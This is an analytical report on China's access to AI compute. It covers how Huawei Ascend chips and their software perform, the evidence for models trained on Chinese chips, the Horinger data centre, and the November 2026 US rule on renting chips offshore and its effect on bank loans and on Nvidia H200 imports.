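Programmers use Nvidia's chips through a software platform called CUDA and Huawei's through one called CANN. Both include libraries of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. They expect Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years but to train on Chinese ones, at a higher cost, when they have to.

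The Shenzhen team's results give an idea of that cost. With the publicly available settings for V4 Pro, its processors spent only 11.7% of their peak speed on useful work. The team reorganised how the processors shared the model, overlapped communication with calculation and rewrote many kernels, which raised the figure to 34.2%. A run the size of V4 Pro's original training would take 8,192 910Cs about five months at the lower rate and less than eight weeks at the higher one. (Utilisation usually falls as clusters grow, so the real times would probably be longer.)

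Many large runs on Nvidia chips do no better than 34%, so CANN's weaknesses don't limit performance to a low level. They do mean that somebody has to optimize the software again for each new kind of model. Ordinary matrix multiplication already ran well, keeping the arithmetic units busy more than 85% of the time. The worst kernel handled part of V4 Pro's new attention method, which picks out the relevant parts of a long text. That kernel took 17% of the calculation time, and its arithmetic units were idle for about nine tenths of that time. The team built an AI agent to rewrite such kernels, so CUDA's head start may matter less as AI models get better at programming.

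Even inference can be difficult. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes running two versions of DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash on 16 Ascend chips. Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and turn off several features that would have made it faster. Under sustained load, hardware errors sometimes crashed the program, so Yu had to add a routine to restart it. Another bug corrupted the model's output without causing an error. Both systems eventually worked correctly, but in a training run, a bug that causes no error could damage the model for days before anyone noticed.

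Heavier use by Chinese developers could make CANN much better. CUDA improved partly because leading AI companies kept pushing Nvidia's chips to their limits and running into problems, which Nvidia then fixed in its software or its next chip. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei. They have a strong reason to optimise because they are short of compute. They also publish more of their methods, so Huawei can see what future models will need.

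Signs of this have appeared in inference. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models on Ascend chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), another Global Times article, gives figures from live operation. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, users typically waited 0.28 seconds for the first token and then received up to 138 a second. One card brought in about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a card running around the clock would bring in $20,000 in about seven weeks, roughly what a new Ascend 950DT was thought to cost before the autumn price rises. However, no service is busy all the time, and this is revenue, not profit. Anyone serving DeepSeek's models on Ascend can now start from DeepSeek's own code and shouldn't have to repeat all of Yu's repairs.

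Huawei gets weaker feedback on training because the best developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them, so its engineers seldom see the hardest training problems. If the November restrictions on offshore rental force more developers to train on Ascend, the switch will probably slow those developers down at first but help Huawei improve CANN faster.

### Checking whether a model was "trained on domestic chips"

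Companies and newspapers use this phrase for very different achievements. Four questions help to sort them out.

- Which stage took place on Chinese chips? Pre-training builds the general model from trillions of tokens. Post-training then refines it, for example with worked examples or by rewarding good answers. Serving the finished model isn't training at all.
- What share of the total compute did they supply? A developer can pre-train on Nvidia chips and do a short final stage on Huawei's.
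- How big was the run? The best measure is the number of operations. Chip counts can mislead, since a 910C contains two processors and some sources appear to count each one.
- What is the evidence? A technical report with settings and measured speeds is worth much more than a company statement, and a model that outsiders can download and test is better still.

| Model | What happened on Chinese chips | Scale | Main evidence |
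|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | Failed attempt at training | – | Secondary account |
| DeepSeek V4 | Mostly inference | – | Technical report, press |
| V4 Pro, adapted in Shenzhen | Post-training | 1,000 chips | Technical report, local government |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Training of one version | – | One analyst's report |
| Seed-OSS (ByteDance) | Pre-training | – | Company statement |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | All training | 50,000 cards | State media |
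| Xing 4 (China Telecom) | All stages | 8,192 cards | Technical report, livestream |

The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek is unusually good at getting the most out of hardware, so other developers would probably have failed too. But the attempt predates most of the cases in the table, so it is weaker evidence about Huawei's current chips and software.

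DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips, so the model doesn't show that the problem has gone away. DeepSeek tested its method for combining expert communication and calculation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and reports that it sped up ordinary inference by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. The test shows that V4's code can run on Ascend, but not that DeepSeek trained the model there. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which relays a report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, describes Ascend's role so far as mainly inference.

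The post-training of V4 Pro in Shenzhen was reported in June as a step towards self-reliance. The city's government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had done the work, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). This is probably the same project that the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute described a month later. That project aimed to make the model better at operations research, the mathematics of problems like scheduling and transport, and raised V4 Pro's average score on four tests from 70% to 77%. The final stage used 10,000 examples. Even at 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 million tokens, compared with 33 trillion in V4 Pro's pre-training. The project is a good demonstration of the software, but it was a very small fraction of the work of building V4 Pro, even counting some additional text that the institute trained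 the model on.

The evidence on Z.ai is limited. Triolo, in the conference reports by Graylin and colleagues, writes that the company trained "a version of GLM-5.2" on Huawei's hardware. This could be anything from a model fully pre-trained on that hardware to a small adapted copy, so GLM-5.2's good test results don't yet count as a success for Huawei's Ascend chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) discusses GLM-Image, an image model from the same company, and reports that a growing number of Chinese laboratories are trying to move earlier stages of training to domestic chips. Image models can be much smaller than leading language models, so success with one is weaker evidence that these chips can train frontier models.

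Huawei's Pangu models are a special case because Huawei also makes the chips, so its engineers can fix problems in either without waiting for a supplier. Triolo expects the Pangu team to be among the first users of the Atlas 950, along with telecom companies and state-backed clouds. If Pangu trains well on it, that will show what the hardware can do when Huawei's own engineers use it. Other developers may not be able to match that even with those engineers' help, as happened with R2.

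China Telecom's Xing 4 is the best-documented success. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the company describes pre-training a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards with MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework. According to Chi and Xu, the company also livestreamed the cluster's operation for three days in November. It has released a smaller model in the series for anyone to download.

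China Telecom designed the model around the chip's weaknesses. The 910C is good at large matrix multiplications but slower at the many small steps between them, and its memory bandwidth is limited. The engineers chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones so the chip would spend more time on large multiplications. This increased training speed by about 10%. They also arranged the work so that the heaviest traffic stayed inside each SuperPoD, where the links are fastest.

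The Xing 4 run was probably still well below the frontier in size. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses to process that token. V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters per token and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴, operations. Xing 4 uses 17 billion parameters per token. If China Telecom trained it on as many tokens as V4 Pro, the run took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of V4 Pro's total and a twentieth of the speculative estimate for GPT-5. Xing 4 was also not among the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in this year's evaluations.

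Meituan's LongCat-2.0 may have been a much larger effort than Xing 4. Chi and Xu report that the company finished "full training" in June on 50,000 domestic cards. They don't name the chip or give the size of the run, but if each card was as fast as a 910C and did useful work at 30% of its peak speed, the cluster could complete a run the size of GPT-5's in about ten weeks. ByteDance's Seed team has also confirmed that it pre-trained its open-source Seed-OSS models on domestic chips to gain experience for larger runs.

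These cases suggest that Chinese chips can now pre-train good models of moderate size, and frontier-scale training on them is plausible but unproven. V5 would be a much better test, because DeepSeek's models compete near the top and outsiders evaluate them closely. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek reportedly wants to install in Inner Mongolia would equal 80,000 H100e, almost as much as Pilz and Khan think the company has today.

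Other developers will probably move more slowly. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to begin with inference, fine-tuning and spare training runs. He thinks they will shift their main pre-training only when the Ascend 950 has proved reliable at high utilisation, or when the supply of Nvidia chips becomes too risky. He also thinks the Atlas 950 "could be a game changer" once leading developers have tested it. That seems possible, but Huawei has only just reached the planned delivery date, and the system is hard to build. Nvidia had manufacturing problems with the 72-chip NVL72, and the Atlas 950 has over a hundred times as many chips.

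### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI computing sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, since nearly all the electricity chips use becomes heat that the cooling has to remove. Several buildings had too little cooling to house powerful AI chips. The four that had enough could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of those four appeared to be running, because one image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and others showed coloured streaks from moving fan blades.

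The equipment now in use draws much less than 286 megawatts. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres, puts it at 170 megawatts. The fourth building should open in late December, but only about 76% of the racks in the area are in use. 76% of 286 megawatts is 217, almost exactly the total Epoch AI expects when all four buildings are running.

Cottier and Bye inferred which chips Horinger uses from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in the United States, the world's largest site, has about 14 times as much computing power. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

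Horinger is still big enough for large training runs. If all its chips worked on one run at 30% of their peak speed, they could complete a run the size of GPT-5's in about a month. A run ten times larger would take most of a year, compared with a little over three weeks at Colossus 2. In practice Horinger would need longer, because it probably serves many customers and its buildings are in two separate zones.

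### Does cheap electricity make up for weak chips?

China can build power supplies quickly, and many people expect this to offset its disadvantage in chips. According to the article *Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips*, Huawei can match better chips by using more of its own, and the extra electricity this takes matters less when power is cheap. Ken Liu, an analyst at the bank UBS, expects China to add 25 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2029, after building 5 gigawatts in the past two years.

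Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, excluding cooling. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e, including cooling. Huawei's customers therefore use at least two and a half times as much electricity for the same work, and spend less on it only if their electricity price is below about 40% of the American price. Government subsidies may bring the price close to that level for some of them.

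But electricity is a small part of the cost either way. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, running 170 megawatts of equipment all year costs about $150 million. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion to build and equip, or $1.6 billion a year if spread over four years. Even free electricity would reduce the yearly cost by only about a tenth. Consistent with this, *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that American data centres are much more cost-efficient and that the result depends heavily on hardware prices.

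Chip supply is a much tighter limit than money. To match Colossus 2, Horinger would need about 2.4 gigawatts of power, which China could probably provide, and 1.5 million 910Cs. Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. Putting all of them in one place would provide only around 60% of Colossus 2's computing power.

The same is true of the country as a whole. Horinger's chips draw about 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 1.5 million chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would need a little over 2 gigawatts, and filling the 25 gigawatts in Liu's forecast would take about 11 times as many chips. Liu says building that fast depends on China making many more advanced chips.

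China has already built data centres where electricity was plentiful and then struggled to use them. Under a national programme, it put large computing centres in western regions with surplus renewable energy, and by 2024 it had 633 large data centres in operation. According to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, in the Australian think-tank publication The Strategist, complaints of overcapacity soon followed, as did reports that China planned to sell the spare computing power.

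Electricity would matter more if American developers ran short of it, or if China could get more efficient chips. According to the same cost comparison, unrestricted access to Nvidia's H200 would make the race in raw performance "extremely close". Huawei's next generation of chips won't help much with efficiency. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950s, adding 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e. That is about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, more than the chips there use now.

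## Renting foreign chips in data centres abroad

A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia gets the speed and mature software that Huawei's chips lack. Until November 2026 it could legally do this at any scale. BIS now requires a licence when a data centre supplies large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

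### Who buys, who hosts and who rents

The chips typically belong to a neocloud, a company that buys them from Nvidia and leases out the computing capacity (AsiaOne, *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, 2026), so the Chinese user often doesn't deal directly with Nvidia. The neocloud borrows much of the money to buy the chips. It may also put them in another company's data centre, where the operator supplies the power, cooling and network connections.

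These companies can be in several countries. PaleBlueDot, a neocloud based in California, wants to raise about $600 million for a site in South Korea that would serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Sometimes a big cloud company takes on several of the roles. Oracle, for example, runs the cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses.

Moving the data abroad is fairly easy. A developer repeating the pre-training of DeepSeek V4 Pro in a foreign data centre would need to send 33 trillion tokens of text. At four bytes per token, that is about 130 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in a little over a day. During the run, the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the data centre.

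After the run, they can copy the model back to China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it would take under 40 minutes to download over the same connection.

Serving customers in China from abroad is harder, because their questions have to leave the country and Chinese law restricts the export of user data. Offshore chips are therefore most useful for training and for serving foreign customers.

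### Why renting was legal when buying was not

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant sending hardware or software out of the country, or letting someone abroad download the software. A customer in Shenzhen who rented time on a chip in Johor was therefore not receiving an export.

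BIS could control exports of the chip to Johor, but a Malaysian or Singaporean buyer generally needed no licence. A Chinese company did, even if it bought through a Malaysian subsidiary, because the October 2023 rule covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. BIS issued guidance on such subsidiaries in May 2026. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) considered it more a clarification than a new restriction. Chinese companies could therefore use Blackwell chips in Malaysia but needed a licence to buy them.

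Chinese developers could not legally import a B300 either. Its total processing performance is nearly three times the ceiling that the US Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2026 for case-by-case review of shipments to China. Its memory bandwidth, about 8,000 gigabytes a second, also exceeds the limit of 6,500 (Federal Register, 2026). Renting was the only legal way for Chinese developers to train on the best Nvidia chips.

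### ByteDance and Alibaba in South-East Asia

ByteDance has the most to lose, since its Seed team has far more compute than any other Chinese developer. ByteDance also depends on companies that provide data-centre space. The biggest of these, DayOne, has paused its planned US share listing, according to *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

Alibaba's position differs because it is itself a cloud company. In September it announced large investments in data centres in China and abroad. In November it warned that the new rule could affect some of its global expansion plans, but said it was still assessing the effects (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Since Alibaba can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips for its own foreign sites, it has to rent them from others or use chips from its subsidiary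 T-Head. This limited access may hurt its training more than its current sales. Jacob Cooke, a consultant in Beijing, told Chan that a significant part of Alibaba Cloud's AI revenue comes from China, where many companies have yet to become customers.

### Moonshot and the training of Kimi K3

Moonshot's K3 is the most prominent model with a reported link to offshore Nvidia chips. On 22 July 2026, a few days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using such chips in Thailand. (A GB300 combines B300s with an Nvidia CPU.) According to China Money Network, he also said Moonshot had possibly used them to train its models. He also accused Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model, but it denies that K3's performance came from copying.

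Kratsios's claim about the chips covers both supplying servers to Moonshot and renting it computing time. In July, a seller would have needed a licence to supply the servers, even in Thailand, but Moonshot needed no permission if it only rented computing time from their owner. His wording also does not make clear whether Moonshot used the chips in Thailand to train K3 itself.

Moonshot's general reliance on offshore Nvidia chips is easier to believe, because the company kept looking for more. In early November it was reportedly trying to get remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It also had a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which it scrapped in the week BIS announced its rule (The Information, *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*).

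The Indonesian deal was large enough to matter for pre-training. If the whole $150 million went on chips, leaving out buildings and networking, it would buy 3,750 B300s at the $40,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. At 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, those chips could repeat V4 Pro's pre-training in about three weeks. Because the chips were leased, the same money could have covered more of them for a short period or fewer for a long one.

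### The threshold of 12 million TPP

BIS issued its rule on 16 November 2026, effective 19 November. The agency wants to stop companies from getting round the controls on shipments by renting chips in third countries. Unusually, BIS (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council rather than to the agency itself.

Renting chips is still not an export under the rule, but BIS controls the supply of chips to the data centres that rent them out. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China. The same limit applies to computing power provided to companies with a Chinese parent, and to companies from Macau and other places under an American arms embargo.

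Dividing the threshold by the TPP of each chip gives

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s, or 12,000,000 / 60,000 = 200 B300s.

These numbers are tiny for a frontier developer. Two hundred B300s fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and draw about 0.4 megawatts, including cooling. The table shows what a developer could do with that much compute, again assuming the chips run at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed.

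| Chip | Number at the threshold | Compute in H100e (8-bit) | Time to repeat V4 Pro's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 758 | about 8 months |
| B300 | 200 | 500 | just over a year |

The older chips do better because TPP fully counts a B300's 4-bit speed, which is of limited use in training. But the difference hardly matters at this scale, since a run the size of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 would take 200 B300s about seven years.

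The threshold leaves more room for inference. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so ten can barely hold K3 at one byte per parameter, and 200 could run up to 20 copies. That might be enough for a small service but not a popular one.

A Chinese developer can't get a large cluster by renting just under the limit at many connected sites. The limit also applies to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A training run spread over several sites would need such a network. Separate services at unconnected sites might each stay below the limit, but it would take 3,350 sites to hold the 670,000 B300e that Pilz and Khan estimate for China's offshore compute.

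If a neocloud buys chips to serve Malaysian companies and later decides to rent them to ByteDance, the change of use can itself require a licence. The same applies to a later owner who had no part in the original sale. BIS also made no exception for American chips that are only a small part of a foreign-made server.

### Five countries and two exceptions

The second main part of the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will ever use them. BIS sees a higher risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says this exemption depends on monthly reports to the government.

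The American exception seems to apply only to this second part. If so, Oracle could receive chips at its own site in Malaysia without a country licence, but its supplier would still need a licence under the first part if the supplier knew that ByteDance would get more than 12 million TPP there. The same would be true of a site in Europe or South Korea, because the first part applies worldwide.

Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, since TikTok uses such a system to choose which videos people see. But the same chips can usually also train a language model, so an inspector who found a hall full of ByteDance's chips would have to check what they were running.

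The exemption may also determine whether PaleBlueDot can build its site in South Korea. The project looks far too big to stay under the threshold, since $600 million could pay for thousands of chips. But Xiaohongshu is a social media company and may want many of them for recommendations. The project's lenders are asking whether the site needs a licence.

### Foundries and existing services

BIS also tightened its rules for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and for the firms that package them. A foundry has to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless it has good evidence otherwise. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based. This could make it harder for a Chinese company to order dies through an intermediary, as Huawei did from TSMC, but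 it doesn't affect the dies Huawei already has.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. After that, according to Morrison Foerster, they could "face future export restrictions" if they carry on without one. This penalty would hurt a neocloud that plans to expand or replace its chips more than one that plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

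The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the details. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites as the main points for companies to raise. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large clusters, but it also formally abolishes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including a special control category for model weights (the trained parameters).

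### First effects on Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent and Alibaba reported their quarterly results in the week the rule took effect. Both acknowledged that the rule could slow their development of new models.

Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the company saw no impact on its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models. These models needed only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. He told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China", whether a company had started leasing abroad early or late.

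A lack of money is not holding Tencent back. Its capital spending in the quarter was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), more than six times as much as a year earlier.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect next year's products and services. The company's revenue from AI and cloud together grew 53% in the latest quarter, and Wu suggested that cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30% and 45% before returning to 50% or more by 2028. He said it was too early to know how the rule would affect the Qwen models.

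Wu also said that T-Head's chips could already train "ultra-large-scale" models, but he did not expect their production to rise substantially until 2027 or 2028. His claim about training deserves some caution because Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong. The admissions of delay are more credible, since executives usually want to reassure investors on these calls.

### Banks hold back loans

The rule began to affect lending almost at once. Banks can't be sure that a neocloud will get its chips, and without chips it has nothing to rent out.

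| Borrower | Loan | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres (owned by Bain Capital) | $6.6 billion | Delayed checks by lenders |
| Zankore (Indonesia) | up to $3.1 billion | Sale of loan shares to other banks stalled |
| PaleBlueDot (South Korean site) | about $600 million | Questions about the need for a licence |
| Aolani (Singapore) | $480 million | Further questions from banks |
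| Digital Halo (backed by Partners Group) | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

The six loans are worth about $11.5 billion in total. The details of Zankore and PaleBlueDot come from AsiaOne, and the rest come from CFi.CN. Citi and JPMorgan also added terms about American export controls to a loan for Bridge, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026).

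Faisal (2026) points out in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* that lenders had not cancelled any of the loans in Bloomberg's late-November report. But a delay can have the same effect as a ban. Manoj Purush, a lawyer in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may demand proof of a licence before they release money for chips. A neocloud then can't buy its chips while it waits for Washington to decide. If the licence never comes, banks may prefer to cancel a loan that the borrower has signed but not yet used.

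The rule also affects projects that are not meant for Chinese tenants, such as Zankore, which the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is developing with Nokia and Nvidia. Zankore's lenders want to know whether it can legally receive chips in Indonesia and rent them out from there. It signed its loan agreement in September but has not yet drawn any of the money.

Banks that avoid Chinese tenants can still find plenty of other data-centre business in Asia. Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific had raised $36.9 billion for data centres in 2026 by 2 December, 45% more than in 2025. The French bank Natixis counts $48 billion of syndicated loans for data centres in South-East Asia since 2023, of which only $3.6 billion went to projects with Chinese owners and tenants. Nvidia has also offered financial guarantees to some customers, which could reassure their lenders.

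The owners of the existing clusters have already bought their chips, and most of the loan problems concern future capacity. Chinese developers' offshore compute may therefore stop growing first, and they may lose part of what they already use only after 17 February.

### What could weaken the rule

The rule requires a licence rather than imposing a ban, and the government could grant licences freely. President Trump has shown he is willing to loosen controls, as he did for the H200. When reporters asked about tensions between the Treasury and Commerce departments, he said that the United States had "a very good relationship with China right now", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the Singapore company Megaspeed to avoid damaging that relationship.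 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the delay. Lutnick's department issues the licences, so who decides on them may matter as much as the wording of the rule.

Enforcement is difficult because you can't tell who is using a rented chip by looking at it. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and the other listed countries must now identify their end users. This information was previously hard to get, as ChinaTalk found when it asked the big American cloud companies.

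The rule also depends on what a supplier knows. American export regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a company can't escape the rule by not asking who its customer is. A customer could still hide behind a company whose ownership is hard to trace. The banks may help uncover such cases, because a lender that fears losing its money has good reason to find out who the tenant is. Purush expects data-centre operators to ask their customers for similar information and to require them to report changes in ownership or use.

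Chinese developers can also reach foreign customers without renting chips. In August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their cloud platforms, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. The American companies would supply the chips and serve their own customers. The threshold covers compute provided "to or for" Chinese companies, and lawyers could argue over whether that includes this arrangement. The arrangement would not help Moonshot train its models.

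A company could challenge the rule in court. The government's position is probably strongest on new shipments, because controlling who receives a chip and for what purpose is a familiar kind of export control. Wiley notes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not fully reversed it. The government's position looks weaker on earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about their legal status "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a reasonable complaint if BIS now treated its old leases as violations.

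Congress could remove much of this uncertainty. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler of New York introduced in 2025 and the House has passed, would explicitly extend the export controls to remote access. If it became law, BIS would have firmer authority over the rental itself, and a later administration would find the policy harder to undo. Senators have also proposed bills that would require the Commerce Department to track AI chips after their sale, which would help with enforcement.

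### China's reply and the host countries

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November by asking for talks and threatening "countermeasures to firmly safeguard its sovereignty, security and development interests" if the United States went ahead with the rule. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ministry also argued that the rule broke agreements between the two countries' leaders and endangered the global chip supply. Beijing has also called the rule "economic coercion".

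The dispute is part of a wider negotiation. Xi Jinping was due to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen within days of the ministry's statement, and the truce that lowered tariffs between the two countries is due to end in January. Licences for offshore data centres would be an obvious request for China to make, since they would help its developers without taking sales from Huawei at home.

Host countries have to weigh their data-centre industry, which has become an important source of growth, particularly in South-East Asia, against their access to American chips. According to Stan, Washington has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, further licence requirements or trade blacklisting. Singapore showed some willingness to cooperate in 2025, when its law enforcement officers joined American agents for on-site checks at Megaspeed. BIS will need similar help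 from Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, because its agents can't inspect a data centre in Johor, for example, without the Malaysian government's permission.

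## Importing foreign chips, with and without a licence

Foreign chips could ease China's shortage faster than any Chinese factory, but the US and Chinese governments must both approve each licensed sale, and since April 2025 they have seldom done so at the same time. Washington first blocked and then allowed two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, and Beijing then kept most of them out. Smuggling has probably brought in several times as much computing power as licensed H200 sales have.

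### The H20 in 2025

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's reduced chip for China, in April 2025. It began to issue licences in July, according to Fortune (2025), and in August it announced a plan to take 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said later that month that the government had not yet published a regulation to implement the plan.

By then Beijing had become the bigger obstacle. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 2025, and only about $50 million worth in the next one, which probably means a few thousand chips. Large orders never came, and Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) blames geopolitics and stronger competition in China. (Nvidia's financial years run almost a year ahead of the calendar.)

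### Permission to sell the H200

The H200 does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026. The H200 is below the policy's limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

BIS requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and the buyer to screen the people who use them. For each product, the total TPP Nvidia ships to China also can't exceed half the total it ships to American customers.

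The US government takes its 25% as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The reason is probably that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Nvidia restarted H200 production in March after Chinese customers placed orders. But in late April, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, Trivium China reported. The Chinese newspaper Global Times blamed Nvidia for demanding non-refundable payment in advance. The complaint was reasonable because Washington had cut off H20 sales to China only a year earlier, and buyers would have lost their money if it did the same with the H200.

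By May, the US government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Beijing relented slightly that month, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites The Information for this and for an estimate that total approvals could stay below 200,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each had an American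 licence for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says that Hong Kong cannot power them. They would need about 840 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts each, the figure for an H100 with its share of the server and cooling.

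### How many H200s Chinese companies received

Nvidia's accounts put a ceiling on its licensed sales.

| Quarter | Chips | Licensed sales to China | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | H20 | none | 0% |
| August–October 2025 | H20 | about $50 million | 0.1% |
| May–July 2026 | H200 | under $890 million | under 1% |
| August–October 2026 | Hopper generation, including H200 | $2.4 billion | 2.2% |

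The third row comes from Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), which gives only the percentage. The last row combines Kress's figure for Chinese sales with the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese customers by late April, so its total H200 sales to them are less than $3.3 billion. In autumn 2025, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan on China's unofficial market, or roughly $37,000 per chip including the rest of the server. If Nvidia received $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, $3.3 billion would buy 94,000 to 132,000 chips.

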